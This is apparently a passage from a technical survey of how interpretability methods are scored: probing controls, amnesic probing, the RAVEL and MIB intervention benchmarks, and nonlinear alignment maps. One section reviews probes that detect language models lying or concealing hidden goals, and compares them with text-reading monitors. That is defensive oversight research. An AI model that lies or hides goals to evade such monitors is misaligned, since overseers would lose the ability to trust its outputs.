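When two tests rank descriptions differently, they may be measuring different qualities. This is the natural reading of the verb and URL examples, where a person can see what each description gets right and what it leaves out. It also fits latents with clear triggers and unclear effects. In that case, someone who wants to steer a model should choose descriptions by an intervention score, and someone who wants to find certain texts should choose by detection on realistic passages, because an average of the two scores would help with neither task.

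A score is harder to defend when it rates "words about boats" and "words about vehicles" equally because the test passages contain no cars, or when it moves from −0.18 to 0.73 while the description hardly changes. These are faults in the scoring method, and researchers can reduce them by using more inactive passages and harder ones.

For most disagreements nobody has checked which reading is right, but there is a simple way to do it. Random error in two scores lowers the correlation between them:

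$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the scores' reliabilities and the errors are independent. The observed correlation between detection and simulation was 0.44. If both scores had a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation would be 0.49, and the two would be measuring substantially different things. With reliabilities of 0.5 it would be 0.88, and most of the disagreement would be noise.

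Reliabilities from one study can't be applied to another. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10 activating passages per latent, while Paulo and colleagues used 100, which should make their scores considerably more stable. Paulo and colleagues also computed all their scores from the same passages, so the scores probably share some errors, which could raise the observed correlation. The missing experiment is to score the same descriptions twice with each test, using fresh passages each time, and compare the correlation between a test's two sets of scores with its correlation with the other tests.

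## Control experiments that reorder probing results

A probe's accuracy, like an explanation's score, can be high for the wrong reason. The probe may have learned the task itself from something simpler, such as the identity of each word, even if the activations don't represent the property clearly. Part of speech is the standard example. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) found that looking up each word's label in the training data gives the right part of speech for 86% of English words. A probe that recognizes words and memorizes their usual labels can therefore score well on activations that contain no information about context. Researchers correct for this with control experiments, which can change how layers, probes or models rank.

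### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed, so that "run" might count as an adjective in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then defined

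$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. The tasks were tagging each word with one of 45 parts of speech and finding the word it depends on grammatically. For each task they compared a simple probe (linear for tagging, bilinear for dependencies) with an MLP probe that had 1,000 hidden units. These are the results in percent for the first layer.

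| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On dependencies, the MLP probe is clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe but clearly less selective. Hewitt and Liang don't conclude that the simpler probe is always better, since the MLP may find syntactic information that a bilinear probe can't. On part of speech, though, the large MLP gains almost no accuracy. Using a much smaller hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 and left its accuracy at 97.2%.

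The order of ELMo's layers also changes. With the linear probe, the first layer has higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). From the first layer to the second, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real task and 6.0 on the control. The MLP probe gives the same reversal on both linguistic tasks. Hewitt and Liang say that the second layer is more selective for every probe, but in their results the bilinear probe is an exception, with a selectivity of 6.7 for the first layer and 6.2 for the second.

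They suggest that probes on the first layer predict part of speech better because words are easier to recognize there. The result supports this explanation, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents part of speech better, because selectivity also rises if a layer makes words harder to recognize while keeping the same information about grammar.

Selectivity can be negative even for a property that the model represents. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative values throughout training for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies in two Pythia models. Both properties depend on context, so they are harder to read from the activations than a random label tied to a word. On another group of tasks, the control scored below zero because the test items never appeared in training, so selectivity exceeded the real probe's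 score. Ranking properties by selectivity is therefore risky when their controls differ in difficulty.

Two controls gave conflicting results in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). The paper's probe, which prompts the language model, reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions whether accuracy on random labels measures only the probe, because representations can also carry the information that the control task needs.

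### The cost of sending the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to predict the labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. If both also have a trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. With a good probe, the labels take few bits to send, but the receiver doesn't start with the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

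The online code does this without sending the probe's weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full cost. Both sides then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total is

$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\,\sum_{m\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(y_m \mid x_m)}$$

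where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_j(y_m \mid x_m)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$ gives to label $y_m$ when it reads activation $x_m$. In this invented example there are 800 labels of two kinds, so a label costs 1 bit without a probe.

| Labels sent | A, bits per label | A, total | B, bits per label | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
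| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All | | 260 | | 390 |

Both probes end with the same code length per label, and we assume they reach the same accuracy. B's total code is 50% longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that level.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo using an MLP probe with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the result for real part-of-speech tags, then for random labels.

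| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7, 96.3 | 173, 302 |
| First | 97.5, 91.9 | 96, 515 |
| Second | 97.3, 89.4 | 115, 717 |

At the embedding layer, accuracy is higher for the random labels, but the code is much shorter for the real tags. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Voita and Titov call accuracy wrong in these cases, which seems too strong. A random label depends only on the word, which the embedding identifies, whereas the tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. So the random labels are more predictable at this layer, although a probe needs more examples to learn them.

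Description length ranks the first layer above the second, as accuracy does. Selectivity, computed from the same table, ranks the second layer higher, by 7.9 to 5.6. The disagreement comes from subtracting the control, not from measuring in bits. If we subtract the code length for real tags from the code length for random labels, the second layer again scores higher, by 602 kilobits to 419.

Code length is also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the first layer had higher accuracy (97.48% to 97.31%), and with another, the second layer did (97.48% to 97.38%). Across five seeds, the two layers' code lengths remained clearly separated.

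In a second control, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings, replaced all the weights above them with random ones, and compared this random encoder with the trained one on seven tasks. On part of speech, the trained first layer was only slightly more accurate than the random one (97.8% against 95.7%), but its code was much shorter (192 kilobits against 294). The trained first layer did better on all seven tasks by both measures, so switching from accuracy to code length widened the gaps without changing the order.

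The one exception in the second layer is coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing). The trained encoder does better there on accuracy and on the online code, but its variational code, which explicitly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, is slightly longer (56.8 kilobits against 54.3). The two codes usually agree, but the choice between them can affect a close comparison.

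### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the search for simple or selective probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

A model computes its representations $R$ from the sentence $S$, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about a grammatical property $T$ than the sentence does: $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. The two quantities are equal if no two sentences share the same representations, because the sentence could then in principle be recovered from them. A random encoder that keeps all sentences distinct would therefore also preserve all the information about $T$ in the text.

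The same definition determines which probe to use. A probe's average cross-entropy in bits is never below $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting it from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information $R$ carries about $T$. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, however complex that probe is. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. They also ask why memorization should count against a probe, since learning a language includes memorizing words.

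Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show the limits of this view. They compared BERT, a 2018 language model, with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT's representation determines the word, so it must contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's. Yet the estimates favored BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, for example, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. The probes had too little data to extract all the information, so in practice the experiment compared how easy it was to extract. They acknowledge this and ask for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

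Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that mutual information is the wrong measure. An encrypted document has as much information about its topic as the readable version, but it is useless to someone without the key. They instead measure usable information, which replaces $H(T \mid R)$ with the lowest loss that any probe in a chosen family, such as linear probes, can achieve. Computation can increase usable information, so differences between layers can be meaningful.

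They also return to ELMo's two layers. Earlier studies subtracted a word-embedding baseline, which penalizes a layer for losing information that the embeddings already had. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the embeddings to both probes and measure what the layer adds. On part of speech, subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while their method gives 0.22 and 0.20. Word identity explains part of the first layer's lead, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, but the order doesn't reverse. This is better evidence about the two layers than selectivity, which favors a layer from which word identity is harder to extract, because here both probes can use word identity.

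*Pareto Probing*, by some of the researchers who raised the objection, offers another reply. Judging representations by simplicity alone would favor a one-hot vector, which only identifies the word, while judging them by accuracy alone would make probing ordinary engineering. Pimentel and colleagues therefore plot the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity and compare whole curves.

With linear probes, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT on part of speech at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. On full dependency parsing, which requires the structure of the whole sentence, BERT has the better curve in all three languages. It also leads in English (0.57 to 0.40 on a summary of the curve) but not in Marathi (0.25 to 0.27). The two experiments measure complexity differently, so the task may not be the only cause of the reversal. But a dictionary does well on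 part of speech, so a model that uses context can gain little on that task.

Ease of extraction seems to me the right thing to compare, because the later parts of a model can also do only a limited amount of computation. But there is no neutral measure of it, since a ranking by usable information applies to one family of probes, and a ranking by description length also depends on how the probe learns.

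### Removing a property from the model

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test this by removing the property and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting words. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it relies on, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

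The table gives results for BERT's final layer when the model can see the word it has to predict. The control deletes the same number of directions, chosen at random. Drops are in percentage points from an original accuracy of about 94%. The last column uses unrounded figures.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Drop after removal | Drop in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 5.3 |
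| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 81.8 | 37.6 | 44.2 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 32.2 | 4.5 | 27.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Probes find the starts and ends of phrases with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. But removing this information slightly improves word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction is only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a substantial correlation, and the accuracies aren't fully comparable, since this baseline reaches 86% on named entities. The phrase results are clearer evidence that a property can be easy to decode but unimportant for word prediction.

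These results apply only to this layer and task, though. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Removing it from some middle layers also lowered performance.

The control also changes the order of the properties. Removing dependency labels does the most damage, but they fall to fourth place once we subtract the damage from removing random directions. Removing the labels took out 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions. Even after the subtraction, the comparison isn't fair, because the control had already reduced accuracy to 12%, which left little room for a further drop. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties.

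*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with two more precise ways of removing a property. Both remove only one direction per label, so they remove 41 directions for dependency labels, while the original method needed to remove 779 in the paper's rerun.

| Removal method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
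|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 | 79.5 | 21.2 |
| Mean projection | 14.6 | 28.7 | 7.3 |
| LEACE | 7.3 | 23.2 | 3.9 |

The numbers are drops in word prediction, again in points. The largest drop is for dependency labels under the original method and for fine part of speech under both newer ones. In the rerun of the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those two results are not evidence of what BERT uses. With the newer methods, removing random directions lowered word prediction by at most 0.4 points, which makes the newer order much more credible.

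### Controls in current probing work

Researchers still use both older controls. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe. *Where meaning lives* (2026) makes selectivity its main score for finding the layer where a word's psychological properties are most accessible. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses selectivity to compare two positions in models that answer questions about images. It was above 25 points at one position and below 10 at the other.

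Many current probes classify whole answers or steps of reasoning, so word identity is no longer the main shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they detect more than position.

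Another common control is a classifier that sees only the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats such a classifier. This control can change the ranking of probes for different properties. For example, a probe with 85% accuracy adds 3 points if the text classifier reaches 82%, whereas a probe with 75% accuracy adds 15 points if the text classifier reaches 60%. The order doesn't always change. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier based on word counts did significantly worse than the activation probe.

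### Probes for truth and deception

A probe for lying needs examples of lies, and researchers often get them by instructing the model to lie. The instruction then predicts the label just as well as the lie does. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for this problem. They collected true answers from models in their ordinary role and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They then placed the true and false answers after the flat-earther's instructions, so the instructions no longer revealed which were false.

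A probe that detects only the instructions would get a perfect AUROC on the original data and 0.5 on the modified data. On the modified data, it would rank below any probe that detects falsehood moderately well on both datasets. Many of the eight probes did fail on the modified data.

To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

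- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward false answers, which makes a false answer more probable.
- In the persona test, the character privately holds a false belief but has no instruction to state it.
- In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues passed all three and performed best overall. All of these probes are linear, so the differences come mainly from their training data. The new probe had an advantage on the compliance test because its training data included answers that conflict with instructions. The team designed it after seeing how the others failed, so its lead needs confirmation on tests that other researchers build.

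*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how far a label for deceptive instructions can differ from actual lying. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under an honest instruction and $d_d$ under a deceptive one, and both are equally common, the two labels agree at the rate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big]$$

If a model lies in 5% of trials when told to be honest and in 60% when told to lie, the instruction and the model's actual behavior agree on 77.5% of trials. A perfect detector of the instruction would then beat a perfect lie detector by an AUROC of 1.00 to 0.78 when both are scored against the instruction. Scored against actual lies, the lie detector would win by 1.00 to 0.81. In the paper's experiments, probes trained on the instruction didn't rank actual lying consistently.

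The same study trained probes on trials in which the model answered truthfully. On these trials the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so the data can't determine which of the two a probe learns to predict. When the model answered falsely, probes on the middle layers still predicted the correct answer, while those on later layers predicted the opposite. A researcher who tested only on truthful trials could therefore choose a late layer for its accuracy and get a probe that fails when the model answers falsely.

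Two papers also differ on what training data a deception probe needs, though their results are compatible. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the system prompt used to contrast honesty with deception explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the training data only 2.5%. It advises developers to decide which kinds of deception concern them instead of collecting more varied facts. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on up to 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds and found that more data improved the detection of hidden side tasks. They included all 28 kinds at every dataset size, so their results show that more examples help within a varied mix, but not how much the variety matters.

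Their best probes also beat monitors that read only the text of an agent's actions, not its reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.987 versus 0.977 on one set of tasks and 0.980 versus 0.976 on another. The leads are small, and in at least one comparison the researchers left out some commercial models because those models blocked too many requests.

In a stronger control from the same paper, two models give the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one is lying. A text classifier could only guess which, while the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The models might differ in some other way that affects the probe's score, but in a further test that compared a model's real hidden goal with other goals, probes reached up to 0.997. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in the same hidden-goal setting, so a negative result from one set of probes doesn't show that the activations lack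 the information.

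## Interventions scored for cause and isolation

Deleting a property can show that a model uses it, but may also damage other information. A more precise experiment changes one attribute to a chosen value and checks that the others stay the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such edits that covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes.

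Suppose a model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France". While the model processes "Paris", a researcher replaces part of the activation with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. If that part encodes the country, the model should now answer "Japan". But if the prompt is "People in Paris speak", the same replacement should leave the answer as "French".

The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the second entity's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The disentangle score is the average of the two:

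$$\text{disentangle} = \frac{\text{cause} + \text{isolation}}{2}$$

In the ideal case, three edits score as follows:

| What the edit replaces | Country | Language | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the country information | Japan | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole activation | Japan | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | France | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An edit with a disentangle score of 0.5 may therefore be useless. Taking the minimum of cause and isolation instead would give both useless edits a 0, and it can also change which method ranks first. Suppose method A scores 0.95 on cause and 0.45 on isolation, and method B scores 0.65 on both. A has the higher average (0.70 to 0.65), but B has the higher minimum (0.65 to 0.45). A drawback of the minimum is that it doesn't change when the higher score improves.

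### Seven methods on RAVEL

The methods in the benchmark differ in how they choose the part to replace. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a linear classifier then picks the components that predict the attribute. The SAE method picks latents the same way. A linear adversarial probe searches for directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. Masking learns which individual neurons to replace.

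Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions by trying out the edit itself. Let the rows of $W$ be $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, and let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations for Paris and Tokyo. The edited activation is

$$h + W^\top W\,(h' - h)$$

so only the part along the learned directions changes. Gradient descent adjusts $W$ until the model gives Tokyo's answer. DAS and masking train only for cause, and Huang and colleagues added multi-task versions that also train for isolation.

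The results below are percentages for Llama2-7B. The cause and isolation scores, with ranks in parentheses, are averages over the five kinds of entity, measured on entities the methods hadn't seen. The last column uses entities they had seen, in new prompts.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle | Disentangle, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 (6) | 87.8 (1) | 60.1 | 65.6 |
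| DAS | 47.7 (2) | 65.2 (3) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task masking | 46.8 (3) | 60.7 (5) | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Masking | 43.3 (4) | 61.0 (4) | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 38.3 (5) | 59.4 (6) | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| SAE | 29.2 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Whole activation | – | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 53.1 (1) | 25.8 (7) | 39.5 | 39.1 |

Of the seven ranked methods, only masking has the same rank on cause and isolation. PCA falls from first on cause to last on isolation, the SAE rises from last to second, and multi-task DAS rises from sixth to first. Multi-task masking drops two places, and DAS and the probe drop one each. Fifteen of the 21 pairs of methods switch order.

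The model answers about 95% of these prompts correctly without any edit, so making no edit would score about 48 on disentangle. PCA and replacing the whole activation score lower, and the SAE and the probe score barely higher. Replacing the whole activation probably falls short of the ideal 50 because the edit covers one token in one layer, which may not carry everything about the new entity.

For verbs, a method can rank well on the disentangle score, which averages cause and isolation, even if it does badly on one of them. Multi-task DAS has the second-best disentangle score, 49.5, with an isolation of 90.2 and a cause of only 8.8. Its edit for past tense works on 1.2% of prompts, so it does almost nothing. PCA has the opposite problem, with a cause of 78.6 and an isolation of 4.0.

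Multi-task DAS has the best average overall, but plain DAS has the best minimum, by 47.7 to 32.5. DAS also has the better minimum on new prompts, though only by 51.1 to 48.2. Taking the minimum for each kind of entity and then averaging puts multi-task masking first on new entities, by 46.0 to DAS's 43.2.

The ranks on cause and isolation also depend on how much of the activation each method replaces. Huang and colleagues found that replacing more dimensions generally raises cause and lowers isolation, and they chose each method's settings for the best average of the two scores. For PCA, that usually meant the largest number of dimensions they tried. A fairer comparison of cause would hold isolation fixed, for instance by comparing each method's best cause score at an isolation of 80.

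Low isolation can come from the model rather than the method. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, so the model may link these attributes. If it computes a city's language partly from the country, an edit that correctly changes the country should also change the language. A perfect score may therefore be impossible. This limit affects every method, so it doesn't explain why their ranking changes.

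### Noise that cancels in the average

In Chanin's five reruns of one Gemma-2 SAE, the standard deviation was 2.8% of the mean for RAVEL's cause score, 2.5% for isolation and 0.2% for disentangle. The smallest reliable gap between two SAEs is therefore 0.075 on cause and 0.004 on disentangle.

Averaging two independent scores can't reduce noise that much. With standard deviations of 0.019 for cause and 0.018 for isolation, independent errors would give the average a standard deviation of

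$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.019^2 + 0.018^2} \approx 0.013$$

and the actual value was 0.001. The errors must therefore nearly cancel, which requires a correlation close to −1. Apparently a rerun that finds a stronger edit also finds one with more side effects. On a smaller SAE the cancellation was weaker but still clear.

The average is a reliable way to compare SAEs by their total, but a single run is much weaker evidence of which SAE is better on cause. In Chanin's comparison of four Matryoshka variants, a different variant scored highest on cause with each of the three training seeds.

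These figures come from SAEs on another model, so they are only a rough guide to Huang and colleagues' table, which reports single runs. Of the 15 pairs of methods that switch order in that table, eight differ by more than 7.5 points on both scores, including PCA and multi-task DAS, and DAS and multi-task DAS. Masking and multi-task masking also switch order, but they differ by only 0.3 points on isolation, so the switch could easily be noise.

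### MIB's causal-variable track

The second track of MIB extends this kind of test from attributes to steps in an algorithm. Mueller and colleagues write a simple algorithm for each task and test whether part of the model's activation plays the role of one of its variables. The main score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of replacements after which the model gives the output the algorithm predicts.

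For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the original question has choices A to D, and a second question has choices W to Z with the right answer in second place. Replacing the position with the one from the second question should make the model answer "B", while replacing the letter should make it answer "X". An edit that replaces both can't pass both tests, so one score covers the intended effect and some of the side effects.

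On the easy ARC questions with Gemma-2, the order of the methods depends on how one combines the layers:

| Method | Answer, average over layers | Answer, best layer | Position, average over layers | Position, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| Masking, neurons | 82 | 99 | 63 | 80 |
| Masking, PCA components | 78 | 98 | 64 | 81 |
| Masking, SAE latents | 70 | 89 | 54 | 70 |
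| Whole activation | 63 | 100 | 43 | 74 |

For the answer variable, DAS leads masking by 6 points on average but trails it by 5 at the best layer. Replacing the whole activation ranks last on average but first at the best layer, probably because in some layers the activation at the chosen token carries the answer but no longer the position, so replacing all of it doesn't disturb the position. For the position variable, DAS leads both on average and at the best layer.

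The best-layer score is the relevant one for someone who needs a single place to edit the model. But a method can score well on it by succeeding only where the task is easiest, while the average includes layers in which the variable may not exist. The test set has 1,188 questions before excluding those the model gets wrong, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain a gap of 5 points. The table doesn't report variation across training runs.

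MIB also includes three of RAVEL's city attributes, but it reports one balanced score instead of separate cause and isolation scores. Half the prompts ask about the edited attribute and half about another, so doing nothing would again score about 50. For the country attribute in Gemma-2, SAE latents average 49 across layers and PCA components average 47.

### SAE latents against plain neurons

MIB's fairest test of SAEs applies the same masking procedure to SAE latents and to plain neurons. Averaged over layers, neurons score higher in all 16 combinations of task, model and variable. The gap is 12 points for the answer variable discussed above and 1 to 4 points on RAVEL. At the best layer, SAE latents lead in three combinations, by one point each. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons for finding these variables.

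That conclusion concerns a single combined score. In Huang and colleagues' results, the SAE scored higher than masked neurons on isolation (67.9 vs. 61.0) but lower on cause (29.2 vs. 43.3). However, the isolation gap is within the rough noise threshold, and the two methods selected their features differently. Huang and colleagues also note that the SAE has a handicap the other methods don't share. It doesn't reproduce the activation exactly, so passing an activation through it can change the model's behavior even before any replacement.

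### Gains from nonlinear maps

DAS can find a variable only if the model stores it along fixed directions. In the 2025 shared task, one team entered two extensions of DAS that drop this restriction during training. One passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small MLP before the tanh. Arad and colleagues report these averages over layers for Llama-3.1:

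| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position (MCQA) | Carried 1 (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| DAS with tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 | – | 53 |
| DAS with MLP and tanh | 83 | 70 | 72 | 81 | – |

The gains on RAVEL's attributes are 8 to 12 points, and they also appear at the best layer. The 4-point gain on MCQA is weaker evidence because its test set is small. The score for the carried 1 didn't improve. Mueller and colleagues had suggested that models might store the carried 1 nonlinearly or might not use it.

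Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls. This is less likely here because the MLP added nothing over tanh alone on RAVEL, so the gains don't seem to grow with the map's power. The team also used the MLP only in training, so the map in the final test may be simpler than the one used in training.

### Can a map align any network with any algorithm?

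The warning rests on a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). Under fairly mild conditions, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

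Roughly, a powerful enough map can identify the network's input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and store it in coordinates set aside for it. After the replacement, the reverse map can produce an activation that makes the network give the required output. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm. Scoring cause and isolation separately doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem also covers an algorithm with separate variables for country and language.

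Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned. For IOI, their algorithm's only variable records whether the names come in ABAB or ABBA order. With a nonlinear map, randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested reached 100% accuracy, even though these models can't do the task. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it, so at those sizes the untrained network ranks above its trained version on this test.

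The choice of map also changes how layers compare. In a small network that checks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, linear maps found the expected variables well in early layers but much less well in the third. Nonlinear maps found them almost equally well in all three layers.

Not every alignment succeeded in practice. An algorithm that copies the first input scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small, because other tests suggest that the network keeps the information.

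### Limits on the map and tests on new data

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps approached perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability at IOI. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favors the linear view, but they can't justify it formally. They advise using only linear maps if there is reason to think the model stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

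Current evidence gives some support for using only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks do store sequences nonlinearly, and researchers who search only with linear maps would probably miss a nonlinear case.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More expressive maps raise this risk, for example by letting the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying more expressive maps on difficult tasks when simple ones fail, since the variable may be represented nonlinearly.

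Another reply is to test the map on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the nonlinear map on different names in IOI, its accuracy dropped sharply, which is good evidence that it had partly memorized the training names. Passing a test on new data is weaker evidence against memorization, because the maps did generalize to new prompts with familiar names.

RAVEL's two settings show that new data can also reorder linear methods. With familiar entities in new prompts, DAS beats PCA on cause by 63.5 to 53.8. With new entities, PCA leads by 53.1 to 47.7, because its score hardly changes while DAS loses 16 points. PCA's lead is below the rough noise threshold, but DAS's drop is well above it.

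Even success on new data wouldn't show which part of the model represents which variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a model and an algorithm under every matched intervention isn't enough to show this. Each variable must also have its own separate block of the model.

An untrained network would be a useful control for the shared task's gains. If the nonlinear versions of DAS also beat the linear one on a randomly initialized Llama, much of their lead would probably come from the map. MIB doesn't currently allow this control, because it keeps only prompts the model answers correctly, and an untrained model would answer almost none correctly.

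## Experiments that optimize the score itself

Sutter and colleagues could align an IOI algorithm with an untrained network because they searched a very flexible set of maps for a high score. Any search for the best-scoring circuit, feature or explanation carries a similar risk. A result can reach the top without identifying the model's mechanism in several ways:

- Gaming: the score rises without the quality it stands for.
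- Overfitting: the result suits the prompts or the ablation in the search and does worse under others.
- Non-uniqueness: many different circuits deserve the top score, so reaching it doesn't single one out.

Gaming and overfitting are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Non-uniqueness is a separate problem, because all the top circuits may have the quality that the score is meant to measure.

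### How selection inflates the winner's score

Suppose each candidate's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus independent noise, and both are normal with the same variance. Quality and noise then contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of a candidate's lead over the average $\mu$:

$$E[\,q - \mu \mid s\,] = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - \mu)$$

This also holds for the winner, because the scores alone decide who wins. The table gives average leads, in standard deviations of true quality.

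| Candidates | Winner's lead in score | Winner's lead in true quality | Lead of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

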